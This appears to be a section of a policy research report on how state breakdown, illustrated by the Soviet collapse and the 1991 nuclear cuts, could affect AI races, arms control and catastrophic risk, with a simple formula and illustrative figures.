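If a country that threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project breaks down, the rival has less to fear and may feel free to speed up. The weakened country also has a reason to act early, while its hackers and missile crews still follow orders. Katzke and Futerman expect a state that can't keep up in a race to consider disrupting its opponent's project. Such a state might normally prefer to steal the opponent's research, which is less likely to start a war, but a disorganised intelligence service might no longer be able to.

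A foreign government could try to deter whoever controls the computers, such as a governor, a military commander or the head of a cloud company. But these people would not have taken part in earlier talks between the two governments, and might not recognise a disrupted training run as a warning.

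## What the Soviet collapse did to arms races and agreements

The Soviet Union, one of the two leading competitors in the nuclear arms race, collapsed in 1991. By the end of the decade, the United States had less than half as many warheads as in the mid-1980s, and its military budget was about a third smaller. Much of this slowdown began while the Soviet Union still looked secure, so these cuts may be weaker evidence than they seem that a race slows down when one side drops out.

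### Warheads and military spending, 1985–1998

In the table below, the American warhead counts are official figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet and Russian counts are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The spending figures come from the Congressional Research Service and are in billions of 2001 dollars. American fiscal years end on 30 September.

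| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads | US defence budget | Of which weapons purchases | Of which research and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 23,368 | 39,197 | 448 | 138 | 46 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000 | 430 | 128 | 48 |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 39,000 | 403 | 99 | 48 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | 35,000 | 371 | 78 | 43 |
| 1992 | 13,708 | 33,000 | 353 | 70 | 42 |
| 1998 | 10,732 | 23,000 | 291 | 47 | 39 |

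The two warhead columns are not strictly comparable. The American figures leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, while the Russian ones seem to include them. The Soviet and Russian estimates also fall by exactly 2,000 every year from 1986 to 1996, so they are evidently a smoothed trend and can't show whether the collapse changed the pace of the cuts.

The American defence budget peaked in 1985, then fell by 17 per cent by 1991 and by another 22 per cent by 1998. It shrank by 3.1 per cent a year before the Soviet Union dissolved and 3.4 per cent a year afterwards, so the collapse hardly changed the rate. About two-thirds of the fall in weapons purchases had happened by 1991. The first cuts came only a few months after Mikhail Gorbachev took office, and they owed more to worries about the American budget deficit than to Soviet weakness.

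Diplomacy had also started to work. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) notes that the treaties of the 1970s had limited launchers but not warheads, and that real reductions came only as relations improved. The Soviet government was in full control of its forces when it agreed to these reductions.

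The American warhead count has a much clearer break. It fell by about 4,300 in the five years to September 1991, then by 5,300 in the next year. After another large cut in 1993, it fell by only about 1,000 over the following nine years. The 1991 crisis therefore seems to have brought a short burst of cuts within a slower decline that had other causes.

The United States kept competing militarily after the Soviet collapse left it without an equal rival. Its spending on weapons fell by 66 per cent between 1985 and 1998, but its spending on research and testing fell by only 16 per cent. The total military budget in 1998 was about the same size as in 1976, in the middle of the Cold War, and it rose by 5.6 per cent the next year.

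### The reciprocal cuts of September and October 1991

The burst of cuts began with the failed coup in Moscow. American officials did not know whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the general staff controlled the Soviet arsenal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. While still on holiday in Maine, President George H. W. Bush told his aides to draft a disarmament proposal. He thought a treaty would take too long, so he wanted to make American cuts that might persuade Gorbachev to make his own.

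Bush announced the cuts on 27 September. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. On 5 October, Gorbachev promised similar cuts to short-range weapons, took Soviet bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert, and stopped nuclear testing for a year.

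Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes these promises as politically but not legally binding, with no means of verification. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Sokov and Potter (2018) recommend the same method when a legislature would resist a treaty, because a president can make such cuts without its approval. The promises also covered weapons that treaties had missed. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) note that arms control agreements have traditionally ignored short-range warheads and those in storage.

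Fear that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons explains the timing of the 1991 cuts better than their content. The National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified documents on the episode, finds that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. It describes the combined result as "real disarmament at lightning speed". By 1991 the American army also had little use for nuclear artillery shells that could only have reached targets in a reunited Germany or its neighbours. Bush gave up weapons he could easily spare so that Gorbachev would withdraw the Soviet weapons that were hardest to guard. He might have offered less if he had had to give up submarine missiles.

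The exchange also depended on Gorbachev being back in charge. Six weeks after the coup, he could still expect the army to carry out his orders. If Bush had made the same offer on 20 August, while the plotters were in power, nobody in Moscow could have accepted it with confidence.

Nobody could verify the cuts, so it was hard to know how fully Russia had kept its promises. In 2009 Norris and Kristensen estimated that Russia had about 2,050 tactical warheads in service and another 3,250 in reserve or awaiting dismantlement, while the United States had about 500 in service. Russia had never promised to destroy all its tactical weapons, so these figures don't prove that it broke its promises.

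### The biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspection system, and Soviet leaders responded by expanding their programme. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat.

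Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Washington and London privately pressed Gorbachev to end it, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991, but the work continued. It is still unclear whether Gorbachev was unwilling or unable to stop it.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and ordered it to end. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's sites. Foreign experts visited some of the civilian institutes, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visits to Russia's military laboratories, which have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. The arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s.

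Kazakhstan, by contrast, let American experts into the large plant it had inherited at Stepnogorsk, which the Soviet Union had built to produce anthrax in wartime. The United States paid to dismantle the equipment. The new government did not want biological weapons and had no military laboratories of its own to protect. In Russia, the organisation that had run the secret programme survived the collapse with its buildings, staff and commanders.

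The nuclear cuts were easier partly because both countries openly had nuclear weapons, so each had something to trade and neither had to confess to anything. The United States had given up its biological weapons more than twenty years earlier, so it had none to offer. A biological programme is also much easier to hide, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax. Yeltsin's order was probably sincere, but it was not enough because the people who had to carry it out could ignore it without anyone noticing.

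### How treaty duties pass to a successor

A change of government, even by force, does not normally cancel a country's treaties, because the state that signed them still exists. If the state breaks up, one part may claim to be the same state within smaller borders. Russia did this in December 1991, when it took over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council and said it would carry out Soviet treaties. The other former republics mostly accepted this.

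The position of the other successor states is less clear. Under a 1978 convention, most treaties of a state that breaks up remain binding on every successor. But few countries have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China have not. In practice, diplomats negotiate the succession to each important treaty separately, as they did for START in the Lisbon Protocol. The parties took until 1997 to settle which states had inherited the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The US Senate never approved the arrangement, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

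A civil war would be harder to deal with, because both sides might claim to be the same state. After the Communist victory in 1949, the defeated government in Taiwan kept China's seat at the United Nations for 22 years. If two American governments each claimed to be the United States, a foreign country might have to choose which one to hold to a treaty, and the government it rejected might feel free to ignore the treaty.

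Promises that are only political have no rules of succession. Gorbachev's nuclear pledges of October 1991 survived the end of the Soviet Union because Yeltsin chose to repeat them. According to Corin, Yeltsin reaffirmed and somewhat expanded them in January 1992. A successor who thought Gorbachev had given away too much could have dropped them without breaking any law.

A collapsing government is an even worse partner for new agreements, because it may be unable to get them through parliament, pay for them or make its own officials obey them. This differs from the commitment problem because the leader may fully intend to keep the promise but no longer be in office or in control.

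START took nearly three and a half years to come into force after Bush and Gorbachev signed it. Bush and Yeltsin signed a second treaty in January 1993, but Russia's parliament took seven years to approve it, and it never took effect. The cuts of 1991 largely avoided these delays because they required orders that the armed forces could start carrying out within weeks.

### The return of nuclear competition

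New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Woolf notes that after it expired on 5 February 2026, neither country had any legally binding limit on its nuclear forces.

Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for a time, but Donald Trump turned the offer down, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Daryl Kimball, who leads the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, criticises Trump for this in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) and writes that there are still no negotiations with Russia or China.

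The main replacement so far is an agreement by Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the other two countries must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Kimball is unimpressed, because the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results.

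Russia could return to the competition because it had kept its weapons laboratories, factories and thousands of warheads through its years of weakness. China's rise took longer. Kristensen and Norris estimated in 2013 that China had about 250 warheads and thought it unlikely to match the United States or Russia for several decades. It now has about 620, still far fewer than either.

The physical reductions have lasted longer than the agreements. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that the United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, and the end of New START does not reverse that. The United States and Russia could load more stored warheads onto their missiles fairly quickly, but rebuilding the arsenals of 1986 would take many years and a great deal of money.

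### Whether an AI race would slow down in the same way

The Soviet case partly supports the idea that a surviving leader would slow down, but most of the differences between the AI race and the nuclear one make a slowdown less likely.

The first President Bush could withdraw nuclear artillery shells with an order to the army because the government owned them. AI models belong to private companies, and an American president who wanted those companies to stop training new ones would probably need a law, or at least their consent. Chinese leaders could act faster, so after an American breakdown they might be better able to slow their own industry, if they wanted to, than Washington would be after a Chinese one.

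Slowing AI development would also cost more than cutting nuclear arsenals did. A country with 20,000 warheads gains almost no security from another thousand and has to pay to guard and maintain them, so cutting the arsenal saved money. A better AI model, however, can earn money, help scientists and attract investors even if no foreign company is close behind. Research and testing, the part of the American defence budget most like AI development, barely shrank after the Soviet collapse. The comparison is rough because that category includes everything from aircraft engines to medical studies, but it suggests that the winner of an arms race may buy less of what it already has while still trying to invent something better.

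Another difference is that if China's AI industry collapsed, several American companies would still be racing each other. Between governments, the comparison holds fairly well. Norris and Kristensen estimated that in 1991 France had 540 warheads and China 435, each less than 3 per cent of the American total, so the United States could retire thousands of weapons without any risk that a third country would overtake it. Likewise, no other foreign country would be close to the United States in AI after a collapse of China's industry.

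If the United States broke down, China would take the lead in AI, but its nearest challenger would be harder to identify. It might be a group of American researchers who had moved to Britain or Canada, or a government with money and chips that hired them. Chinese leaders would have less reason to relax than Bush had in 1991, because they could not be sure how far behind these challengers were or whether the American companies would recover.

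The Soviet collapse also followed several years of improving relations between Washington and Moscow. Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, and Bush trusted him enough to cut US weapons first and wait for him to respond. Nothing similar has happened between Washington and Beijing over AI. If either state broke down now, the other would have to show restraint towards a country it still regarded as a dangerous rival.

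### The White House accord and other AI commitments

The most prominent American commitment on AI is the accord that Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). They agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

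The accord is not law, though *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that legislation could follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) unflatteringly summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In one respect, the accord might survive the government's breakdown better than the pledges of 1991, because the companies made the promises themselves and would still exist if the presidency were in dispute. Companies that had already hired auditors and set up safety teams could keep them, and some probably would, because their customers, insurers and foreign regulators would still care.

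The weakness is enforcement. A company that breaks its word now risks the president's anger, and perhaps a binding law, but neither threat would mean much if two people claimed to be president and Congress could not function. The planned oversight board might lose its authority, or each claimant might appoint a separate board. An auditor could still find that a company had skipped its safety tests, but might have no official to report this to.

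Giving the accord legal force would help most in a short crisis. Courts could keep enforcing a law during a disputed succession, and the company's lawyers would have a reason to refuse an improper order. A law would help less in a civil war, and if the country broke up, each successor state would decide whether to keep it.

Understandings between the United States and China are weaker still. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no treaty or inspections back that agreement. The Arms Control Association's list of main points from the Shenzhen statement does not include AI. If either government lost control, its successor would have no legal duty to keep the 2024 promise, and the other country would have no way to check whether it did.

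A breakdown might still create an opening for reciprocal limits like the one in 1991. If both sides feared that a faction would use an advanced model for cyberattacks or to design a biological weapon, the surviving government could restrict its own most dangerous systems and invite the other to do the same. Each would need a leader whose orders the laboratories obeyed, and would have to give up something it could do without. Confirming that a laboratory had deleted a model would be much harder than confirming that an army had dismantled a warhead. Moving chips out of a contested region, or shutting down a large data centre that satellites can watch, would be easier to check than deleting a model and slower to reverse.

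## How much state breakdown adds to catastrophic risk

The philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea of a risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future. He distinguishes risk factors from existential risks, such as asteroid impacts, which could themselves destroy humanity or its long-term potential.

Ord measures a risk factor by asking how much the total risk would fall if that factor were removed. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he says he thinks removing war between great powers would cut this century's existential risk by about a tenth. He puts the total at one in six, so great-power war would account for about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. These numbers are his own judgement, but they let him compare great-power war directly with threats such as asteroids, which he thinks contribute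 far less.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) also count as a risk factor anything that reduces people's ability to respond to a catastrophe. They argue that present-day AI could be a risk factor, for example by feeding fears of an arms race that discourage safety precautions. State breakdown fits both parts of their definition, because it could lead to a nuclear war and could also leave a country unable to contain a pandemic with unrelated causes.

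How much a breakdown adds depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts several million deaths or "severe disruption to the social and political global order". An American breakdown would probably meet the second condition by itself, so asking how much it adds to the risk would be circular. A threshold based on deaths avoids this, and ten million is reasonable. A civil war could still exceed that without nuclear weapons, since China's Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 killed perhaps 20 million people.

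### A formula for the added risk

The chance of a catastrophe is an average of two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

P(catastrophe) = P(breakdown) × P(catastrophe given breakdown) + [1 − P(breakdown)] × P(catastrophe otherwise)

If breakdown were impossible, only P(catastrophe otherwise) would remain. Subtracting it from the total gives the amount that breakdown adds:

added risk = P(breakdown) × [P(catastrophe given breakdown) − P(catastrophe otherwise)]

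Suppose that over ten years a country has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 6 per cent if it does and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The possibility of breakdown adds 5% × (6% − 2%) = 0.2 percentage points of risk, which raises the total from 2 to 2.2 per cent. These figures and all those in the table below are invented.

| Change from the starting figures | Chance of breakdown | Catastrophe given breakdown | Catastrophe otherwise | Added risk, in percentage points |
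|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Breakdown is twice as likely | 10% | 6% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Catastrophe after a breakdown is twice as likely | 5% | 12% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe without a breakdown is twice as likely | 5% | 6% | 4% | 0.1 |
| Breakdown makes hardly any difference | 5% | 2.5% | 2% | 0.025 |
| Breakdown is extremely dangerous | 5% | 30% | 2% | 1.4 |
| Breakdown makes the world safer | 5% | 1% | 2% | −0.05 |

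The added risk depends most on the chance of a catastrophe given a breakdown. Doubling that chance multiplies the added risk by two and a half, because the 2 per cent risk that would exist without a breakdown stays the same. This chance is also the hardest input to estimate. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a breakdown is almost harmless or extremely dangerous, and the added risk in the rows for those two views differs by a factor of 56. By comparison, annual breakdown rates of half a per cent and Walter's 4 per cent give ten-year chances of a breakdown that differ by a factor of seven.

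The formula can mislead if the two chances differ for reasons other than the breakdown. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that if a catastrophe is more likely given a risk factor, the risk factor is also more likely given a catastrophe, so probabilities alone don't show which causes which. For example, a country losing a major war might use nuclear weapons and also suffer a coup. If we compared it with a peaceful country, we would wrongly attribute dangers from the war to the coup. The difference in the formula should include only the change in risk caused by the breakdown itself.

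### The case that American destabilisation is a neglected danger

The fullest argument for treating American destabilisation as a global risk comes from the effective altruism movement, which looks for causes where money and work do the most good. The author wrote it in 2022 for a competition to find such causes and published a longer version in July 2024, just after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump.

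The argument begins with political polarisation, which media companies profit from and party primaries encourage by rewarding politicians who appeal to their most committed voters. The author expects this to end in authoritarian rule or civil conflict, most likely after a failed attempt to seize power. A weakened United States would have a smaller advantage over China, so both would have more reason to compete over military uses of AI and biology. A great-power war or the loss of nuclear weapons would become more likely, and cooperation on AI safety, disease and climate change would collapse.

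The evidence for these links varies a lot:

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation leads to civil conflict or authoritarian rule | Factional partial democracies had high rates of instability from 1955 to 2003 | Good for poorer countries, weak for rich democracies |
| Civil conflict leads to clashes with other states | Civil wars raised the probability of militarised disputes by 50 to 80 per cent | Fairly good, but few of the countries had nuclear weapons |
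| Breakdown weakens control of nuclear weapons | The Soviet coup of 1991 and several crises over custody | Good for temporary loss of control, but no known theft of a warhead |
| American decline speeds up military AI | Mathematical models and strategic arguments | Weak, and the effect could go either way |
| Breakdown ends cooperation on shared dangers | Mostly argument, and the Soviet collapse brought more nuclear cooperation | Weak |

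The author considers the effect on climate change the most important part of the case, but on Ord's figures this is the wrong emphasis. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that climate change has about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, compared with one in ten for AI. A breakdown's small effect on the danger from AI could therefore matter more than a large effect on the danger from climate change.

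The author estimates about a 60 per cent chance of destabilisation within ten years and considers 15 per cent the lowest reasonable estimate. But these figures cover authoritarian rule and sufficiently severe entrenched minority rule as well as civil conflict, so they are too broad to use as the chance of state breakdown in the formula. If breakdown made up a third of the 15 per cent, for example, the right input would be 5 per cent. The 15 per cent is also not a statistical lower bound, because it was not derived from data or a model.

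The estimate rests mainly on the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The author thinks it could easily have become much worse, for instance if the rioters had caught members of Congress or held the building for a day. This is plausible, but the rioters did neither, which also supports the author's best reason for doubting the estimate. Millions of Americans said Joe Biden had taken power illegitimately, yet only thousands came to Washington to act on it. The author also accepts that a professional army is a strong obstacle to a seizure of power, and is unsure whether Walter's 4 per cent applies to the United States.

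Four years later, the prediction looks more accurate about authoritarianism than about civil conflict. American democracy ratings have fallen sharply, but the armed forces have not divided. Someone using the broad definition could say the forecast is coming true, even though the part that matters most for nuclear weapons has not happened.

The claim of neglect also needs narrowing. In 2024 the author added a projection that foundations had given $6 billion to pro-democracy work in the 2021–22 cycle, so that work is not neglected. Ord had warned that the idea of a risk factor can lead people to work on causes that already have plenty of support, because almost anything good for society, such as better education, might reduce existential risk a little. Planning for what would happen to warheads and AI laboratories in a breakdown seems far more neglected than reducing polarisation.

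### Research on collapse and chains of disasters

*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2013) uses game theory to model factions that can either accept the political order or rebel at some loss to themselves. In the model, a small amount of discontent is usually harmless, but it can cause a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power.

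If this is right, outsiders can learn little about how safe a government is from how strong it looks, and they might have almost no warning before it breaks down. That would be particularly dangerous in a nuclear-armed state, because moving nuclear weapons out of unstable regions takes time. But Lawson and Oak lacked precise data and tested the model mainly by varying its assumptions, so it is more useful for explaining how a sudden collapse could happen than for predicting one.

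*Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018) treats global risks as a network in which one can trigger another. Its list for each year from 2013 to 2017 includes state collapse, alongside financial crises, infrastructure failures and the breakdown of global governance. The network approach is useful for finding indirect routes to disaster, such as a financial crisis that leaves a government unable to pay its guards. However, the entry for "state collapse or crisis" does not separate nuclear powers from other countries.

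*Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a 2026 Nuclear Threat Initiative paper by Nick Ritchie, argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could disrupt food, water, power and finance far from the explosions and overwhelm governments. If so, a breakdown that led to nuclear use might cause further breakdowns elsewhere, possibly in other nuclear states. A formula that includes only one breakdown and one catastrophe leaves out this feedback and may understate the worst outcomes.

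### Limits of nuclear risk estimates

The cryptographer Martin Hellman spent years urging scientific institutions to estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, his efforts eventually led Congress to order a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), gives no such estimate. The committee found too little direct evidence for an empirical estimate and said that an overall figure "may have little or no policy relevance". Near misses and false alarms provide some information, but analysts have to fill the gaps with expert judgement. The committee thought a future nuclear war might well start for reasons that current analysts have overlooked.

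State breakdown may be one of those reasons. The conflicts the committee describes are all between governments, such as the United States and Russia, or India and Pakistan. The committee mentions the Soviet collapse mainly when discussing stolen nuclear material. Even a good estimate of the risk of war between stable states would not give the probability of a catastrophe if a state broke down.

Surveys show how far expert judgements differ. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters, or roughly 2.4 and 0.5 per cent per decade if spread evenly over the period. The Carnegie Endowment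 (2025) ran a pilot study on the same kind of disagreement, reasoning that the size of the disagreement gives some idea of how uncertain the forecasts are.

Estimates of the present risk differ fivefold, so any precise figure for a hypothetical breakdown is unconvincing. The National Academies suggest that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful than estimating absolute risks. The formula can be used for such comparisons. Suppose that a plan to secure warheads reduced the chance of a catastrophe after a breakdown from 6 to 4 per cent, and that the chance without a breakdown was 2 per cent. The plan would halve the added risk whether the chance of breakdown was 1 per cent or 30 per cent. A government could therefore decide that such a plan was better than another without knowing how likely the state was to break down.

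### Whether past survival is reassuring

No internal crisis in a nuclear-armed state has so far led to a nuclear attack. This may be evidence that breakdown is less dangerous than pessimists think.

A longer record of survival is stronger evidence that the risk is low. Ord uses a similar argument for natural threats. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if natural disasters had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1 per cent a century. He does not extend this argument to human-made dangers, because they are too recent.

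The record of nuclear states in turmoil is very short, with five crises if we count France in 1961, China in the Cultural Revolution, the Soviet collapse, Pakistan's upheavals and the Wagner mutiny. If each had a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all five without one would be 0.94^5, or about 73 per cent. At 2 per cent it would be about 90 per cent, so the record is weak evidence for choosing between the two rates. It would take about 49 such crises without a catastrophe to reject a 6 per cent rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

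The record is evidence against extreme pessimism, such as the view that half of such crises would end in catastrophe. But none of the five crises was a civil war in a nuclear superpower, so even this conclusion may not apply to the worst kind of breakdown.

Selection effects also make humanity's survival weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a crisis that had killed everyone. This matters much less for a catastrophe that killed ten million people, because billions of others would remember it.

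### Whether a delay to AI would offset the danger

A breakdown that slowed AI development might reduce the risk from AI while increasing other risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* (McAleese, 2022) roughly models the effect of a delay. McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research reduces this chance by about one percentage point. He estimates that each year of delay also adds only 0.003 percentage points of risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and asteroids.

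On these figures, an American breakdown that postponed superintelligence by two years would reduce AI risk by two points. With a 5 per cent chance of breakdown, this would take 0.1 points off the total risk, cancelling half of the 0.2 points added in the first example.

However, the calculation assumes that safety research continues at the same pace. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in five years, so research would reduce the risk by five points. If a breakdown delayed it to seven years but halved the pace of research, research would reduce the risk by only 3.5 points, leaving AI risk 1.5 points higher than without the breakdown. With research at half speed, the delay would have to be longer than five years to lower AI risk.

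McAleese also warns that war, or even just worse relations between major powers, could increase AI risk by making cooperation harder and competition more reckless. A well-designed superintelligence might also help control other dangerous technologies, and his 0.003 points don't include the harm from delaying that help. A breakdown could still reduce AI risk, particularly if it stopped construction for many years while safety research continued in other countries. But it would be an extremely harmful and unreliable way to gain time.

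### Overlap with great-power war

Much of the danger from a breakdown would come through war between great powers, which Ord already counts as a risk factor. Adding the risk from breakdown to the risk from great-power war would count some disasters twice.

Suppose that great-power war adds 1 percentage point to the total risk and breakdown adds 0.2, of which 0.15 comes from wars that a breakdown would cause. Removing both would lower the risk by 1.05 points, not 1.2, because the 0.15 is counted in both figures. If great-power war had already been prevented, preventing breakdowns would lower the risk by only another 0.05 points. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the contributions of risk factors do not have to add up to the total, because each measures what would happen if that factor alone disappeared.

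Despite the overlap, preventing breakdowns would still remove the full 0.2 points in these figures while great-power war remains possible. But an organisation already working to prevent war between the United States and China may also be reducing much of the danger from breakdown. The exceptions are threats that need no foreign war, such as an unauthorised launch, stolen nuclear material or the careless use of an advanced AI model by a desperate faction.

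The background danger also changes over time. In a 2024 update to his book, Ord wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had left the nuclear situation "markedly worse than anyone anticipated" when he was writing the book. More tension could make a breakdown more dangerous, because rivals would be quicker to suspect an attack, but it also increases the risk without a breakdown. The risk added by a breakdown therefore grows only if tension raises the danger more with a breakdown than without one.

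### Failed forecasts of collapse

People have often predicted the collapse of the United States or China, and so far they have been wrong. In 2001 Gordon Chang predicted that China's Communist Party would fall within about ten years, and when that time was nearly up he moved the date to 2012. The Russian academic Igor Panarin predicted that the United States would break into six parts in 2010.

These failed forecasts are good evidence against confident predictions. If China had faced a 10 per cent chance of collapse every year since 2001, it would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of lasting 25 years. At half a per cent a year, its chance of lasting that long would have been 88 per cent. The failed forecasts are therefore very weak evidence against a low but persistent risk.

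Experts have also missed collapses that did happen. Few Western specialists expected the Soviet Union to dissolve when it did. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik did predict a collapse, asking in a 1970 essay whether the country would survive until 1984. He was only seven years off, but in 1985 his forecast would have looked like another failed prediction of collapse.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. An expert may therefore have useful knowledge about what a successor state would do with its warheads, but no special ability to predict whether the old state will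 break up.
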